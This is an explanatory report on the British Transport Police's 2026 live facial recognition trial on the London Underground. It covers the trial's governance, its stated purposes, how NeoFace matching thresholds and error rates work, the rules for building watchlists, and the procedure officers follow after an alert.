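# The live facial recognition trial on the London Underground

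## What is the trial, and who runs it?

On 11 August 2026 the British Transport Police (BTP), the force that polices the railways of England, Scotland and Wales, began using live facial recognition on the London Underground. The first deployment was at Victoria station, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026), and extended a trial the force had been running at London's mainline stations since February. BTP runs the trial, and its officers choose the stations, draw up the list of people to look for, watch the screens and approach travellers. Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the Underground, supports the trial and hosts the cameras.

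Transport for London (TfL, 2026) stated in its announcement that British Transport Police runs the trial with its own trained staff. Some accounts attribute the trial to others. TechRadar named the Underground in its headline, *London Underground is trialing live face scanning from today*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) named TfL, and objected that the cameras treat the public like suspects.

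Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of passers-by in a live camera feed with a watchlist, which is a set of face images of wanted people. Police assemble a watchlist for each deployment, meaning one authorised session at one place. When a passing face resembles an image on the watchlist closely enough, the software alerts officers to a possible match. An officer then compares the image with the person and decides whether to speak to them.

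Ordinary CCTV records whoever passes without making any such comparison, and the people in the footage stay anonymous unless somebody recognises them. With LFR, the software checks every face the camera captures clearly enough as the person walks by, whether or not anything has happened.

LFR also differs from retrospective facial recognition, in which police compare an image they already hold, such as a still from a shop camera after a theft, with a database of known faces. BTP has done this for years. It made 4,727 such searches in 2022, more than any other British force except the Metropolitan Police (the Met), which polices most of London, according to Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* (2023). Live scanning of crowds is new for BTP. In June 2026, BTP said it did not use a third kind, in which an officer photographs a person on the spot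 and runs the picture through a database. BTP's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which sets the rules for the trial, covers only the live kind.

### From London Bridge to the Underground

British Transport Police (BTP) announced the trial in November 2025, after a mass stabbing on a train at Huntingdon earlier that month (Biometric Update, *British Transport Police to trial live facial recognition on railway stations*). *BTP to trial use of live facial recognition at stations* (Jacques, 2025) reported on 27 November that the trial would begin within weeks and run for six months at selected London transport hubs.

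The trial started later than the announcement implied. BTP first switched on the cameras at London Bridge railway station on the afternoon of 11 February 2026, as ADS's *British Transport Police launch LFR tech trial* (2026) reported the next day. The force promised to publish the date and place of every deployment online beforehand. Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* also reported this promise, as well as calls for the government to halt the spread of the technology.

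Other mainline stations followed. In June, British Transport Police (BTP) listed a deployment at Euston for the 11th. By August, according to Transport for London, BTP had used live facial recognition at King's Cross and Liverpool Street. Network Rail, the public body that owns Britain's main railway infrastructure, manages these stations. Other forces often work from vans parked at the roadside. That isn't possible on a station concourse, so BTP puts its cameras on a bright yellow mast and removes it afterwards.

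A six-month trial starting on 11 February would have ended on about 11 August, the day of the Victoria deployment. On 10 August, British Transport Police said in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* that the trial would now end in November and that deployments would rotate between Underground and Network Rail stations. The whole Underground phase therefore falls within the extension. TfL's director of security, Siwan Hayward, spoke of monitoring the effects over "the next four months", which would run into early December.

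Victoria is the only Underground station either body named in its August announcement. No list of the Underground stations BTP used after Victoria has been found, although BTP undertook to publish the trial's locations. BTP's policy also requires the force to record the date, duration, location and number of alerts for each deployment in a central register, so the information should exist.

The trial's announced end date has passed, but as of 5 December 2026 no statement has surfaced that it finished on time or that BTP extended it again, and no evaluation has appeared. In the most recent press account of the results, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, published on 30 September, Liang (2026) reported that BTP had scanned more than 500,000 faces without making an arrest directly from the technology.

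British Transport Police said it would carry out a full assessment of the outcomes and the lessons for future planning after the pilot. Its policy also requires a review of each deployment within 31 days. Separately, TfL plans independent research into how safe people feel at the start and end of the programme. That research may show whether people feel safer, but the effect of the cameras will be hard to isolate because officers accompany every deployment, and passengers may feel safer simply because they noticed more police.

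### Who decides, and who only takes part

BTP's B Division, whose area includes London, is responsible for the trial. An officer of superintendent rank or above must authorise each deployment in writing, although an inspector may do so in an emergency. The authorising officer must judge whether the deployment is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim.

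Three levels of command then run the deployment. A Gold Commander sets the strategy and appoints the team, a Silver Commander has tactical charge and can stop the deployment at any time, and a Bronze Commander supervises the officers on the concourse. The Gold Commander may be the same person who authorised the deployment, which somewhat weakens the authorisation as an independent check. An internal board above the commanders, chaired by BTP's head of intelligence, approves the documents and any changes to them.

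The policy allows three kinds of deployment. Most of those BTP has described in public are proactive, meaning that the force picks a station based on crime data or intelligence. BTP may also deploy LFR when it has credible information that a particular person will be at a particular place within a certain time, but the watchlist must then be limited to people connected with that information. The third kind is for protecting critical infrastructure and public events under threat. Transport for London said that BTP chooses the Underground stations using operational intelligence and an analysis of crime data, which fits the proactive kind.

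Several other bodies helped prepare the trial but do not run it. At the launch in February, BTP thanked Network Rail, the Department for Transport and the Rail Delivery Group, which represents the train companies. In August it also thanked TfL and the Mayor's Office. TfL has opened its stations to the trial, consulted interested groups, promoted the trial as a safety measure and arranged the research on perceptions.

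The role of the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, is less clear-cut than City Hall's statements suggest. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reported that the mayor's spokesperson said his office for policing and crime would "continue to scrutinise and oversee" the use of LFR in the capital. That office oversees the Met, but BTP answers to a separate body, the British Transport Police Authority. The mayor does chair TfL, however, so he has a say in whether the cameras can enter Underground stations at all.

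### The reasons given

British Transport Police (BTP) presents the trial mainly as a test of how effective LFR is on the railway, what it does for public safety and how the public responds. In its answers to common questions, BTP says it also wants to learn whether the technology would suit the force in future. The Met and other forces had already used LFR on the streets for years, so BTP's case for its own trial rests on the setting. Passengers make more than three million journeys a day across Great Britain, most passengers are only passing through, and stations are cramped. Chief Superintendent Chris Casey, who leads the project, similarly said that BTP went underground to assess LFR in a different transport environment. He did not say which differences he expected to matter.

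The policing purpose of the trial is to find people wanted by the police or the courts. BTP's policy gives the example of a man whose DNA links him to a serious sexual assault at a London station. The police know who he is and have a photograph from an earlier arrest, but they have only an old address and their enquiries have failed to find him. If he still travels by train, a camera on a concourse might pick him out. BTP also sees LFR as an alternative to publishing a suspect's picture on social media.

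BTP describes a wider range of targets for the trial than TfL does. TfL's announcement says that the trial focuses "solely on people sought in connection with serious offences", but Casey, quoted in the same announcement, included people who may be breaching bail conditions or court orders. One of the examples in BTP's policy is a football supporter under a banning order, whom officers might look for at St Pancras before an international match abroad. Such a person may not be wanted for anything, and the camera would be used to check whether he is obeying the order.

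TfL's main reason for the trial is violence against women and girls. Hayward called LFR a potentially "powerful additional tool" for finding people wanted for sexual and other high-harm offences, and argued that it could help prevent incidents. Kaya Comer-Schwartz, the deputy mayor for policing and crime, said the Met's use of facial recognition was already taking wanted criminals off the streets, and that she was pleased to see TfL and BTP exploring it for the transport network.

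The Met's deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). This is good evidence that LFR can find wanted people in some places. TfL's announcement goes further, describing the technology as "proven" to deter criminals and ultimately to reduce crime, but it cites no study. The number of arrests cannot show whether LFR reduces crime, because it does not show how much crime there would have been without the cameras. Success on a high street also may not carry over to a station, as BTP's own case for holding a trial implies.

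The problem TfL wants to address is large. BTP recorded 14,249 offences of violence against women and girls in 2025/26, up from 12,116 the year before, according to the British Transport Police Authority's *1 July 2026 Agenda Pack / Full Authority* (2026). Better reporting and recording may account for part of this rise of about 18 per cent. Sexual offences rose much less, from 2,650 to 2,680, and the force solved 21.3 per cent of them. All of these figures cover BTP's whole network, not just the Underground.

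### TfL's research on women's and girls' safety

To support its argument, TfL cites research that the agency 2CV carried out for it in May 2024 among more than 3,000 women, girls and parents across London. Of 150 girls aged 13 to 16, 116 (77 per cent) said they had experienced unwanted sexual behaviour in the previous twelve months on a journey involving public transport, and 136 had seen it happen to somebody else. In a larger group of 1,006 respondents, 400 (40 per cent) said they had decided against a journey by public transport because they felt unsafe.

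A sample of 150 is small. If 2CV had drawn it at random, the 77 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Even at the bottom of that range, about 70 per cent of the girls would have had such an experience within a year, and the problem would not be minor after any plausible correction.

Transport for London (TfL) reported that women and girls raised live facial recognition themselves when 2CV asked what would make them feel safer and more willing to travel. This counts in the trial's favour because it means some of the people TfL hopes to protect want the technology. But TfL did not say in the announcement how many of them raised it, or how they ranked it against more staff or better lighting.

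The research also predates the first deployment at a TfL station by more than two years, so it could not test whether LFR makes anyone safer. BTP builds its watchlists only from custody images it holds itself, which are photographs police take of people they have arrested. If a man gropes a schoolgirl on a crowded train and BTP has never arrested him, the camera will not trigger an alert when he walks past. It will also miss a man BTP has arrested before if nobody has reported or identified him this time and he is not on the watchlist for another reason. Men in these two groups may be responsible for much of the behaviour the girls described. LFR could help find offenders whom police have already identified but cannot locate, but the survey does not show what share of the problem they account for.

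### The earlier trial at Willesden Green

Press reports have confused the LFR trial with an earlier test of AI cameras on the Underground. In 2022 and 2023 TfL tried software at Willesden Green, a station in north-west London, that analysed CCTV images and raised an alert when someone seemed to be behaving in a particular way, such as evading a fare. It had no watchlist and did not identify anyone by their face, whereas an alert in BTP's trial means that someone appears to be a person on the watchlist.

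The wrongly flagged children in City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* come from earlier trials, not BTP's. The headline suggests that BTP's cameras mistook children for wanted criminals in the first days of the trial, but the article traces the concern about accuracy to "previous AI monitoring trials on the tube", including one aimed at fares.

The mistake matters because the two systems make different kinds of error. Fare-evasion software can misread a movement at the ticket barrier, so a child can trigger it whatever their face looks like, while facial recognition can mistake one face for another. Facial recognition may well have difficulty with children too, but the errors at Willesden Green are not evidence of that, and they cannot be counted among the false alerts in BTP's trial.

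## How does a passing face become an alert?

BTP uses NeoFace, facial recognition software from the Japanese technology company NEC. Suppose a man whose photograph is on the day's watchlist walks across the concourse at Victoria. In a few seconds the software must find his face in the video, check that the picture is good enough and convert it into a string of numbers. It then compares those numbers with the set it holds for each face on the watchlist, and alerts an officer if any set is similar enough. If the software misses him, nobody finds out, so misses are much harder to count than false alerts.

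### The equipment on the concourse

The cameras on BTP's yellow mast can turn, tilt and zoom, and they film at up to 30 frames a second. A server locked inside the mast runs the software. An operator follows the results on a laptop, and officers on the concourse carry handheld devices. The equipment weighs more than 200 kilograms in total, according to British Transport Police's *Equality Impact Assessment (EIA)* (2026), and BTP puts striped barriers around the mast so that people with impaired sight don't walk into it.

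The system runs separately from the main network of British Transport Police (BTP). Under the procedure in BTP's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026), officers copy the watchlist onto an encrypted USB stick at a police site, carry it to the station and load it once they have tested the equipment. The software can therefore compare travellers only with those images, not with every photograph the force holds. The supplier has told BTP that it has no remote access to the system, but BTP's policy allows engineers to ask NEC or its partner Bedroq for "remote support". Both can be true if the support is advice by telephone, but the policy does not specify this.

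British Transport Police (BTP) calls the algorithm NeoFace M40. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, ran the main independent test of NeoFace for British police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), which reports that test, gives the version as NeoFace V4. BTP uses both names in its equality assessment and relies on the NPL test as evidence about its own system. The test results apply directly to the trial only if both names refer to the same algorithm.

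### From video frame to template

NeoFace searches each frame for faces, then checks whether each one is usable. It has adjustable settings for how reliable the detection is, how squarely the face points at the camera and how many pixels lie between the eyes. If a wanted man's face fails these checks in every frame, the software never compares it with the watchlist and raises no alert, however good his custody image is.

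An equipment failure during the NPL test showed how much these settings matter. On a day in August 2022 when Cardiff reached 33°C, the heat disabled the police cameras. Officers replaced them with a single camera and skipped the usual adjustments. Faces in the new footage were smaller and less directly facing the camera, and the software recognised significantly fewer of the volunteers. When Mansfield ran the footage again with settings that accepted such faces, accuracy returned to its earlier level. Looser settings also improved recognition in the London footage, but some of the extra faces they accepted were of poor quality and more likely to match the wrong person.

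The software converts each usable face and every photograph on the watchlist into a template, the string of numbers it uses for comparison. British Transport Police says in its policy that templates are specific to each algorithm, so if the force changed its algorithm it would have to make new ones from the original photographs.

The quality of those photographs matters too. Mansfield's test used about 180,000 custody images from the Met. The software could not process roughly 2,000 of them at its default settings, some because they showed the face in profile. Mansfield left these out rather than adjust the software to accept them, because poor watchlist images had tended to cause more false alerts in earlier deployments.

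### How the software learns to tell faces apart

Modern facial recognition generally uses a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, to turn the pixels of a face into a template. Nobody decides in advance what each number in the template should represent. BTP's policy describes the software as "analysing key facial features", which may suggest that it measures the length of a nose or the width of a jaw, but modern systems generally don't work from a list of such measurements.

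Developers train such a network on many photographs of many people, with several photographs of each person. In one common method, they show it three at a time: two of one person and one of somebody else. The network produces a template for each. Training aims to make the distance between the two templates of the same person smaller than the distance to the stranger's template, by at least a set margin. In symbols, if A₁ and A₂ are photographs of one person, B is a photograph of another and m is the margin, the aim is:

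d(A₁, A₂) + m < d(A₁, B)

Whenever a trio fails this test, the training procedure slightly changes the network's values so that the first two templates move closer together and the third moves away. After millions of these corrections, the network responds less to things that vary between photographs of one person, such as lighting and expression, and more to things that differ between people. NEC may use a different training method.

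A well-trained network can also tell apart faces that were not in its training photographs, so BTP can add somebody to a watchlist with a single custody image, without retraining the software. But if the training photographs include few people from a particular group, the network may be worse at telling their faces apart, which is one possible cause of the bias that critics fear.

### Comparing two templates

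A real template typically contains hundreds of numbers, but the invented example below uses three. The template of the passing face is (0.80, 0.60, 0.00). One common way to compare two templates is to multiply their corresponding numbers and add the results. If each template has a length of 1, as these do, identical templates score 1 and unrelated ones score around 0.

| Watchlist image | Template | Calculation | Score |
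|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | 0.384 + 0.360 + 0 | 0.74 |
| B | (0.48, 0.36, −0.80) | 0.384 + 0.216 + 0 | 0.60 |
| C | (0.80, −0.60, 0.00) | 0.640 − 0.360 + 0 | 0.28 |

BTP has set the similarity threshold at 0.64, so on this scale the software would report image A as a possible match and ignore the other two. It would then show the operator and the officers the camera picture and the custody image side by side. NEC may calculate its scores differently, but the principle is the same.

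The alert has to arrive quickly. In BTP's policy, "recognition time" is the delay between a face appearing in the zone of recognition and the alert. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second covers seven metres in five seconds, which may be enough for officers to lose sight of him on a crowded concourse. The operator also needs time to look at the two pictures.

In Mansfield's test, photographs of the same person typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The volunteers included identical twins, whose photographs scored in that range against each other. The software still told the twins apart in the live footage, but both were on the test watchlist, so each had their own photograph as a better match. If police were looking for only one of them, the other would probably trigger a false alert.

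### The threshold and the two error rates

Two rates measure the system's performance. The true recognition rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that produce an alert. If ten people on the list each walk past once and the software correctly reports nine, the rate is 90 per cent, with one miss. The false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces the system processed.

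BTP's policy defines the false alert rate in two slightly different ways. The main text bases it on the number of false alerts, and the glossary on the number of people who trigger them, so a traveller who triggers two false alerts counts twice under the first definition and once under the second. The policy also distinguishes the system's rate from an operational rate, which excludes alerts that the operator dismisses. If the software raises five false alerts among 100,000 faces and the operator dismisses four, the system's rate is 1 in 20,000 and the operational rate is 1 in 100,000, so a published rate is hard to interpret unless BTP states which one it is.

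The threshold affects both rates because the scores of wanted people overlap with those of everyone else. The invented figures below show each passing face's best score against the watchlist, for 100 passes by people on the list and 100,000 by people who are not.

| Best score | Passes by people on the watchlist | Passes by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | 6 | 99,900 |
| 0.56 to 0.60 | 6 | 70 |
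| 0.60 to 0.64 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.64 to 0.68 | 15 | 4 |
| Above 0.68 | 65 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the software catches 88 of the 100 wanted people who pass and raises 30 false alerts. Raising the threshold to 0.64 cuts the false alerts to five, but the software misses eight more wanted people, catching only 80. Raising it again to 0.68 prevents only four more false alerts, leaving one, and the software misses another 15 wanted people, for a total of 35.

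Mansfield's measurements show the same pattern. As the threshold rose from 0.56 to 0.64, the true recognition rate fell from 94 to 79 per cent and false alerts among the volunteers disappeared. NEC's default is 0.60, so BTP has accepted more misses to get fewer false alerts.

No threshold can eliminate both false matches and missed matches. Even in Mansfield's separate test with still photographs, the highest score between two different people, leaving out the twins, was 0.653, slightly above BTP's threshold. In 13 of about 4,000 searches, the correct match scored below 0.653, often because glasses or shadows obscured the eyes.

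A longer watchlist also raises the false alert rate, because each image is another chance for a stranger to look similar. If a passing face has a small probability p of wrongly matching any one image, its probability of wrongly matching at least one of N images is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly N × p. A list ten times as long therefore produces about ten times the false alert rate. Mansfield used this approximation to convert results from a list of 178,000 images to lists of 10,000 and 1,000.

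BTP's policy, by contrast, states that the false alert rate depends greatly on how many people the system processes and less on the length of the watchlist. But BTP calculates the rate by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of faces processed. More travellers increase both numbers, so the rate stays about the same unless crowding makes the pictures worse.

### Why 0.64 does not mean 64 per cent

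British Transport Police's policy defines the score as a measure of how similar two images are. The force calls 0.64 a "confidence threshold" in its answers to common questions and a "confidence rating" in its data protection assessment. Both phrases could mislead readers into thinking that an alert at this score has a 64 per cent chance of being right.

The chance that an alert is right also depends on who is in the station. Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, the software catches 80 per cent of people on the watchlist and wrongly reports one in 10,000 others. If ten people on the watchlist and 10,000 others pass, officers can expect about eight true alerts and one false one, so nearly 90 per cent of alerts will be right. If nobody on the watchlist passes, every alert will be false.

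Scores from different products are not comparable either. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a rival product recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers' passes at a threshold of 55, while NeoFace recognised the same share on the same footage at a threshold of 0.60.

### What a station does to performance

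The software needs enough detail in each face. British Transport Police says current systems usually require 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and that a typical 2-megapixel camera can cover at most three or four people side by side.

A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. Such a camera's picture is usually 1,920 pixels wide, and an adult's eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart. If the picture covers a three-metre width of concourse, about 40 pixels lie between the eyes; if it covers six metres, only about 20 do. The NPL test required at least 60 in the London footage, which a single camera can provide only across about two metres.

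BTP can narrow the flow of passengers with barriers, but people then bunch together and block the camera's view of the faces behind them. At a threshold of 0.60, the true recognition rate in Mansfield's test was 91 per cent when up to 70 people a minute walked towards the camera and 85 per cent when there were more. On the busiest day, the software recognised 91 per cent of passes by volunteers taller than 170 centimetres and 77 per cent of passes by shorter ones. The most likely cause is that taller people blocked the camera's view, though age may explain part of the gap because many of the volunteers that day were teenage police cadets. A Tube station at rush hour may well be more crowded than the shopping streets in the test.

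Crowds can also overload the computer. A person who takes three seconds to cross the zone of recognition appears in about 90 frames, so the software has many chances to get a good picture even if he looks down for a moment. But when there are too many faces to process, it skips frames to catch up and loses some of those chances. Operators can limit how many faces it analyses in each frame, although a low limit may leave some people out.

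The camera works best when a face is straight on and evenly lit. It is mounted on a mast and points down at people, and BTP acknowledges in its equality assessment that the steeper angle could cause errors with wheelchair users and very short people. Hats, head coverings, eating and smoking can also interfere, as can an old custody image that no longer looks like the person.

Lighting may be easier for facial recognition on the Underground than on the street. BTP's policy warns against strong sunlight, which casts hard shadows, and the artificial light below ground is at least steady. The NPL test was filmed outdoors on five bright, sunny days, so it cannot show whether better light makes up for the Underground's denser crowds.

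### Counting the people the system misses

Officers can count false alerts because each one appears on a screen. Misses are harder to count, since a wanted person who passes unrecognised looks like any other traveller in the records. To measure the true recognition rate, testers need people whose movements they know.

To test how often the system recognises people on a watchlist, BTP uses a "blue watchlist" of police officers and staff who have volunteered their photographs. At the start of a deployment, the volunteers walk through the zone of recognition, and testers compare the number of passes with the number of alerts. If the volunteers make 20 passes and the system recognises 16, the measured rate is 80 per cent, but with so few passes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 56 and 94 per cent. BTP would need to combine results from many deployments to get a precise figure,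 and tests run before the crowds arrive would still not show how rush hour affects the rate.

The NPL test applied the same idea on a larger scale. Mansfield's team recruited 405 people, most of them through agencies that supply film extras, and had them walk through police deployments in London and Cardiff among the ordinary crowd. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after every pass. The route took at least a minute because NeoFace ignores a second alert for the same person within 30 seconds. The team later replayed the video against a watchlist that included the volunteers and compared the alerts with the log of about 4,000 passes.

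Even this careful test probably overstates how often the system would recognise a real suspect. The testers photographed the volunteers around the time of the walks, in good light and without glasses, whereas a custody image may be years old. They also told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Many travellers do look down at their phones, and someone who knows that police are looking for him has a reason to. However, compression had damaged some of the recorded video, so live footage might have given slightly better results.

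## Who can be put on the watchlist, and what do officers do after an alert?

Under its policy, British Transport Police (BTP) can put people on a watchlist if a court has issued a warrant for them or if BTP wants to question them about an offence. It can also list people who are on bail or subject to one of eight kinds of order, such as a stalking protection order. BTP compiles each watchlist no more than 24 hours before the deployment, and its head of intelligence or a deputy must approve it. A list usually holds between several hundred and a few thousand people.

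People on bail or under an order may be obeying every condition, so the policy adds two requirements for putting them on the watchlist. They must live or offend in the police division where the deployment takes place. They must also have a condition that lets officers check on them without suspecting a breach, or one that they would break by being at the Underground station. For example, a man whose bail bans him from Victoria would qualify for a deployment there, but a man whose only condition is to report to a police station every Monday would not.

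### Offence categories A, B and C

For warrants, questioning and bail, whether someone can be put on the watchlist also depends on the offence. British Transport Police (BTP) sorts offences into three categories, and the full list is in the same document as the February version of its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026).

| Category | BTP's description | Examples | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
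| A | Serious offences | Riot, stalking, threatening someone with a knife in public, importing drugs | Anyone sought for the offence |
| B | Victim-based crimes | Burglary, actual bodily harm, indecent exposure, bicycle theft, graffiti | Anyone sought for the offence |
| C | Most other offences | Fare evasion, shoplifting under £200, begging, littering | Only people whose case involves domestic violence or violence against women and girls |

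Transport for London (TfL) told passengers that the watchlist covers people linked to "serious and high-harm offences including robbery, knife crime and sexual assaults". British Transport Police says in its FAQ that the pilot is not intended for minor infractions. Category A and much of category B fit these descriptions, but category B also includes stealing from a buffet trolley, selling football tickets without authority and possessing some controlled drugs. Few passengers would guess from TfL's announcement that someone wanted for questioning about graffiti is also eligible.

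Not everyone who is eligible is put on a watchlist. The authorising officer chooses types of offence for each deployment, and BTP must be able to justify including each person as necessary and proportionate. Its lists may consist mostly of people sought for violence and sexual offences. The results that BTP has promised to publish include the number of people on each list but not their offences, so outsiders can't use them to check this.

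The exception within category C serves TfL's aim of reducing violence against women and girls. Indecent phone calls, for instance, are a category C offence, but a man wanted over them can be put on the watchlist if BTP has marked the case as violence against women. A reasonable argument for this is that a minor offence may belong to a pattern of harassment. However, it means that BTP's grading of seriousness is not the only test.

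In February, British Transport Police's rules allowed a child under 13 on a watchlist if the force took legal advice first. By August it had excluded under-13s for the rest of the pilot because it could not get that advice quickly enough, according to its revised *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026). For anyone aged 13 to 17, the Gold Commander must weigh the seriousness of the offence, public safety and the risk of misidentification. That risk is higher for children because their faces change quickly and a custody image soon goes out of date.

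British Transport Police (BTP) left missing people off its watchlists when the trial began because it wanted to consider the effects on data protection and equality first. Its policy treats finding them as a possible future use. BTP's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) excludes missing people from the pilot but keeps a separate category for people who present a risk of harm to themselves or others. Someone at risk of suicide could therefore still qualify for a watchlist, even if nobody had reported them missing.

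### Who is likely to pass the camera

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, says in its guidance that a watchlist should be specific to an operation or a defined policing objective and not excessive for its purpose. British Transport Police therefore needs some reason to expect the people on its list to be at the station. This can be a home address nearby, an offence committed nearby or intelligence about a person's movements.

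British Transport Police also accepts a much broader reason, "the transient nature of criminal mobility on the railways", meaning that people who offend on the railway travel around. This could apply to almost anyone suspected of a railway offence, and the force's policy describes the people on its lists as having already offended on the network. The authorising officer may include people without specific intelligence about their location, after considering how serious the offence is, what risk they pose and what kind of place the station is.

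Suppose a man lives in Croydon and is wanted for an assault at Euston. BTP could list him at Victoria because trains from Croydon stop there, and at Euston because the assault happened there. It could probably justify King's Cross too, because railway offenders move about. The test has to be somewhat loose, since police use the camera when they don't know exactly where to find someone. But a looser test puts more people on the list who will never come near the station, which makes the list's length a worse guide to how many arrests to expect.

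### Where the photographs come from

Under its data protection assessment, British Transport Police (BTP) can use images from the Police National Database, which pools records from forces across the UK, when it has no custody image of its own. Staff must check that police hold the image lawfully, and leave the person off the list if they can't be confident of that. BTP can therefore look for someone whom only another force has arrested, provided that BTP itself wants them. In February it had no procedure for adding people at another force's request. BTP's public answers differ from the assessment, stating that the force uses only custody images it holds itself.

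The check on lawfulness matters because a custody image proves only that police once arrested the person. BTP acknowledges in the assessment that a watchlist might include images police should already have deleted.

In exceptional circumstances, the Gold Commander can also add a still from CCTV. The commander must record why the threat is imminent and why other measures would not be enough, and rate the intrusion on privacy from one to five. The assessment calls the person in such a still an "unidentified suspect", so BTP could search for someone whose name it does not know. CCTV stills are often of lower quality than custody images, and BTP accepts that using them may produce more false alerts.

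BTP's documents are inconsistent about how far this exception goes. The policy mentions only CCTV, and the data protection assessment says images will come from policing systems. But the form for emergency additions, in BTP's published appendices, has boxes for pictures from members of the public and from social media. BTP's *Appropriate Policy Document* (2026), which covers uses outside law enforcement, also allows an image from a non-police source with high-level authorisation. BTP may never have used any of these exceptions, but its public answer that only its own custody images are allowed is wrong.

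### The example of the technology expo

One example in British Transport Police (BTP) policy is a large international technology expo. The organisers face credible threats of disruption and possible violence from people who object to the event's data-privacy practices. In this example, BTP compiles watchlists of people who have tried to force their way into similar events or have explicitly threatened attendees.

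In this example, everyone on the list has done something or threatened to do it, and merely objecting to how the event handles data is not enough. But BTP does not describe these people as wanted, charged or subject to an order. Someone who pushed past a security guard at a conference two years ago, and whom police never pursued, would seem to qualify.

The policy's formal criteria are tighter than the example. The expo would be a protective security operation, BTP's term for deployments such as those at public events under threat. To add someone to the watchlist, BTP would need reasonable grounds to suspect them of committing, or being about to commit, a serious crime or an offence that threatens public safety, unless another criterion applied. An explicit threat of violence would often meet that test, but an old attempt to get into a different event might not. An officer who followed the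 example instead of the criteria could list people who do not qualify.

For protective operations, BTP can also list anyone with a conviction or caution under the Terrorism Act 2000, the Terrorism Act 2006 or the National Security Act 2023. The policy sets no time limit, and the person need not be wanted for anything. Under the 2000 Act it is an offence to display a banned organisation's flag in a way that suggests support for it, so someone with an old conviction for this could be listed.

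Authorising officers must consider whether a deployment would discourage people from joining a lawful protest. This matters for the expo, where peaceful protesters against data collection might have to decide whether to walk past a face scanner. The courts can also review police discretion over LFR. In April, Holgate and Farbey (2026) ruled on a challenge to the Met's policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

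### How an officer authorises a deployment

An officer who wants a deployment applies in writing to the authorising officer, normally a superintendent. The application sets out the deployment's purpose, place and times, the supporting intelligence and the types of offence. In an emergency, an inspector or chief inspector can authorise the deployment, but they must tell a superintendent as soon as reasonably practicable. The superintendent can then continue, change or stop it. An emergency may be an imminent threat to life, or of serious harm to people or property. Under British Transport Police policy, it may also be a short-lived chance to gather intelligence or investigate a crime, if the matter is serious enough.

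The superintendent approves the types of people to look for, usually before British Transport Police (BTP) has compiled the names. The Gold Commander later reviews the finished list, including its breakdown by sex, race and age, and can call off the deployment. It is unclear how well this review worked at first, because BTP said in its February data protection assessment that it did not create or keep such breakdowns and was still building a dashboard to show the ethnic make-up of its lists.

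Before authorising a deployment, the superintendent must apply a three-stage test of proportionality:

1. The deployment must be likely to achieve a policing objective, and crime data or intelligence must support that expectation.
2. No less intrusive method may be able to achieve the objective effectively. The superintendent considers ordinary police work, such as door-to-door enquiries, as well as using LFR for a shorter time, with fewer cameras or somewhere else.
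3. The benefits must strike a fair balance with the intrusion. The superintendent weighs how much the deployment would achieve and whether it would protect other people's rights against how serious the intrusion is and how many people it affects.

Requiring an officer to expect success is awkward in a trial meant to find out whether LFR works on the railway. In February a superintendent could cite the Met's arrests as a reason to expect it. By the end of September LFR had still not led directly to an arrest on the railway, and a superintendent who took that record seriously would have found the first stage harder to satisfy.

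The outcome of the second stage depends largely on how the officer words the objective. British Transport Police's data protection assessment lists alternatives such as more patrols, manual review of CCTV and retrospective facial recognition. It concludes that if these are insufficient, LFR is the least intrusive way to identify wanted people reliably "in real time". LFR will nearly always pass if the objective is to recognise people in a crowd as they walk past, because hardly any alternative could do that. If the objective is instead to arrest 300 particular people, the superintendent can compare LFR with visits to their homes and workplaces, which affect far fewer bystanders.

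At the final stage, the superintendent may also count it in LFR's favour that other methods would need many more officers. That is a legitimate consideration for a force with limited staff, but it means weighing a saving for the police against an intrusion on passengers. The policy also suggests that people on a busy central London street can expect less privacy than people in a quiet suburban park. By that reasoning, using LFR in a crowded station is relatively easy to justify, even though the camera scans more people there.

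### From the alert to the conversation

Suppose the software flags a woman at Victoria as a possible match for someone wanted on a burglary warrant. The operator compares her picture with the custody image, allowing for poor light, a head covering or an old photograph, and logs the alert. An engagement officer, whose job is to speak to people on the concourse, then makes the final decision on whether to approach her.

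Under British Transport Police policy, officers must consider the facial comparison and assess the risks, including whether the person may be carrying a weapon, before approaching someone after an alert. If both the comparison and the risk assessment support an approach, officers should generally make one.

BTP promises in its public answers that there will be "two levels of human adjudication" before officers approach anyone. In one part of its policy, the operator assesses alerts before working with the engagement officer, but in the step-by-step account the operator *or* the engagement officer reviews the alert, so one person's judgement could be enough.

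The engagement officer may be in plain clothes but must say at the start that they are a police officer. They then try to find out who the woman is, perhaps by asking for a driving licence or checking her name and date of birth against police records. They can arrest her on the warrant if she is the wanted woman, but if she is somebody else, the alert no longer justifies the stop.

If someone is on the watchlist because of bail conditions or a court order and the officer finds no breach, the encounter should end without an arrest. An alert can therefore be correct, and the conversation justified under BTP's rules, even if the person has done nothing wrong that day.

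The engagement officer reports the result to the operator, who records it. BTP calls the alert a confirmed true alert if the person was the one on the watchlist and a confirmed false alert if not. Staff remove wanted people from the day's list once officers have spoken to them, so that they do not trigger another alert and get stopped again.

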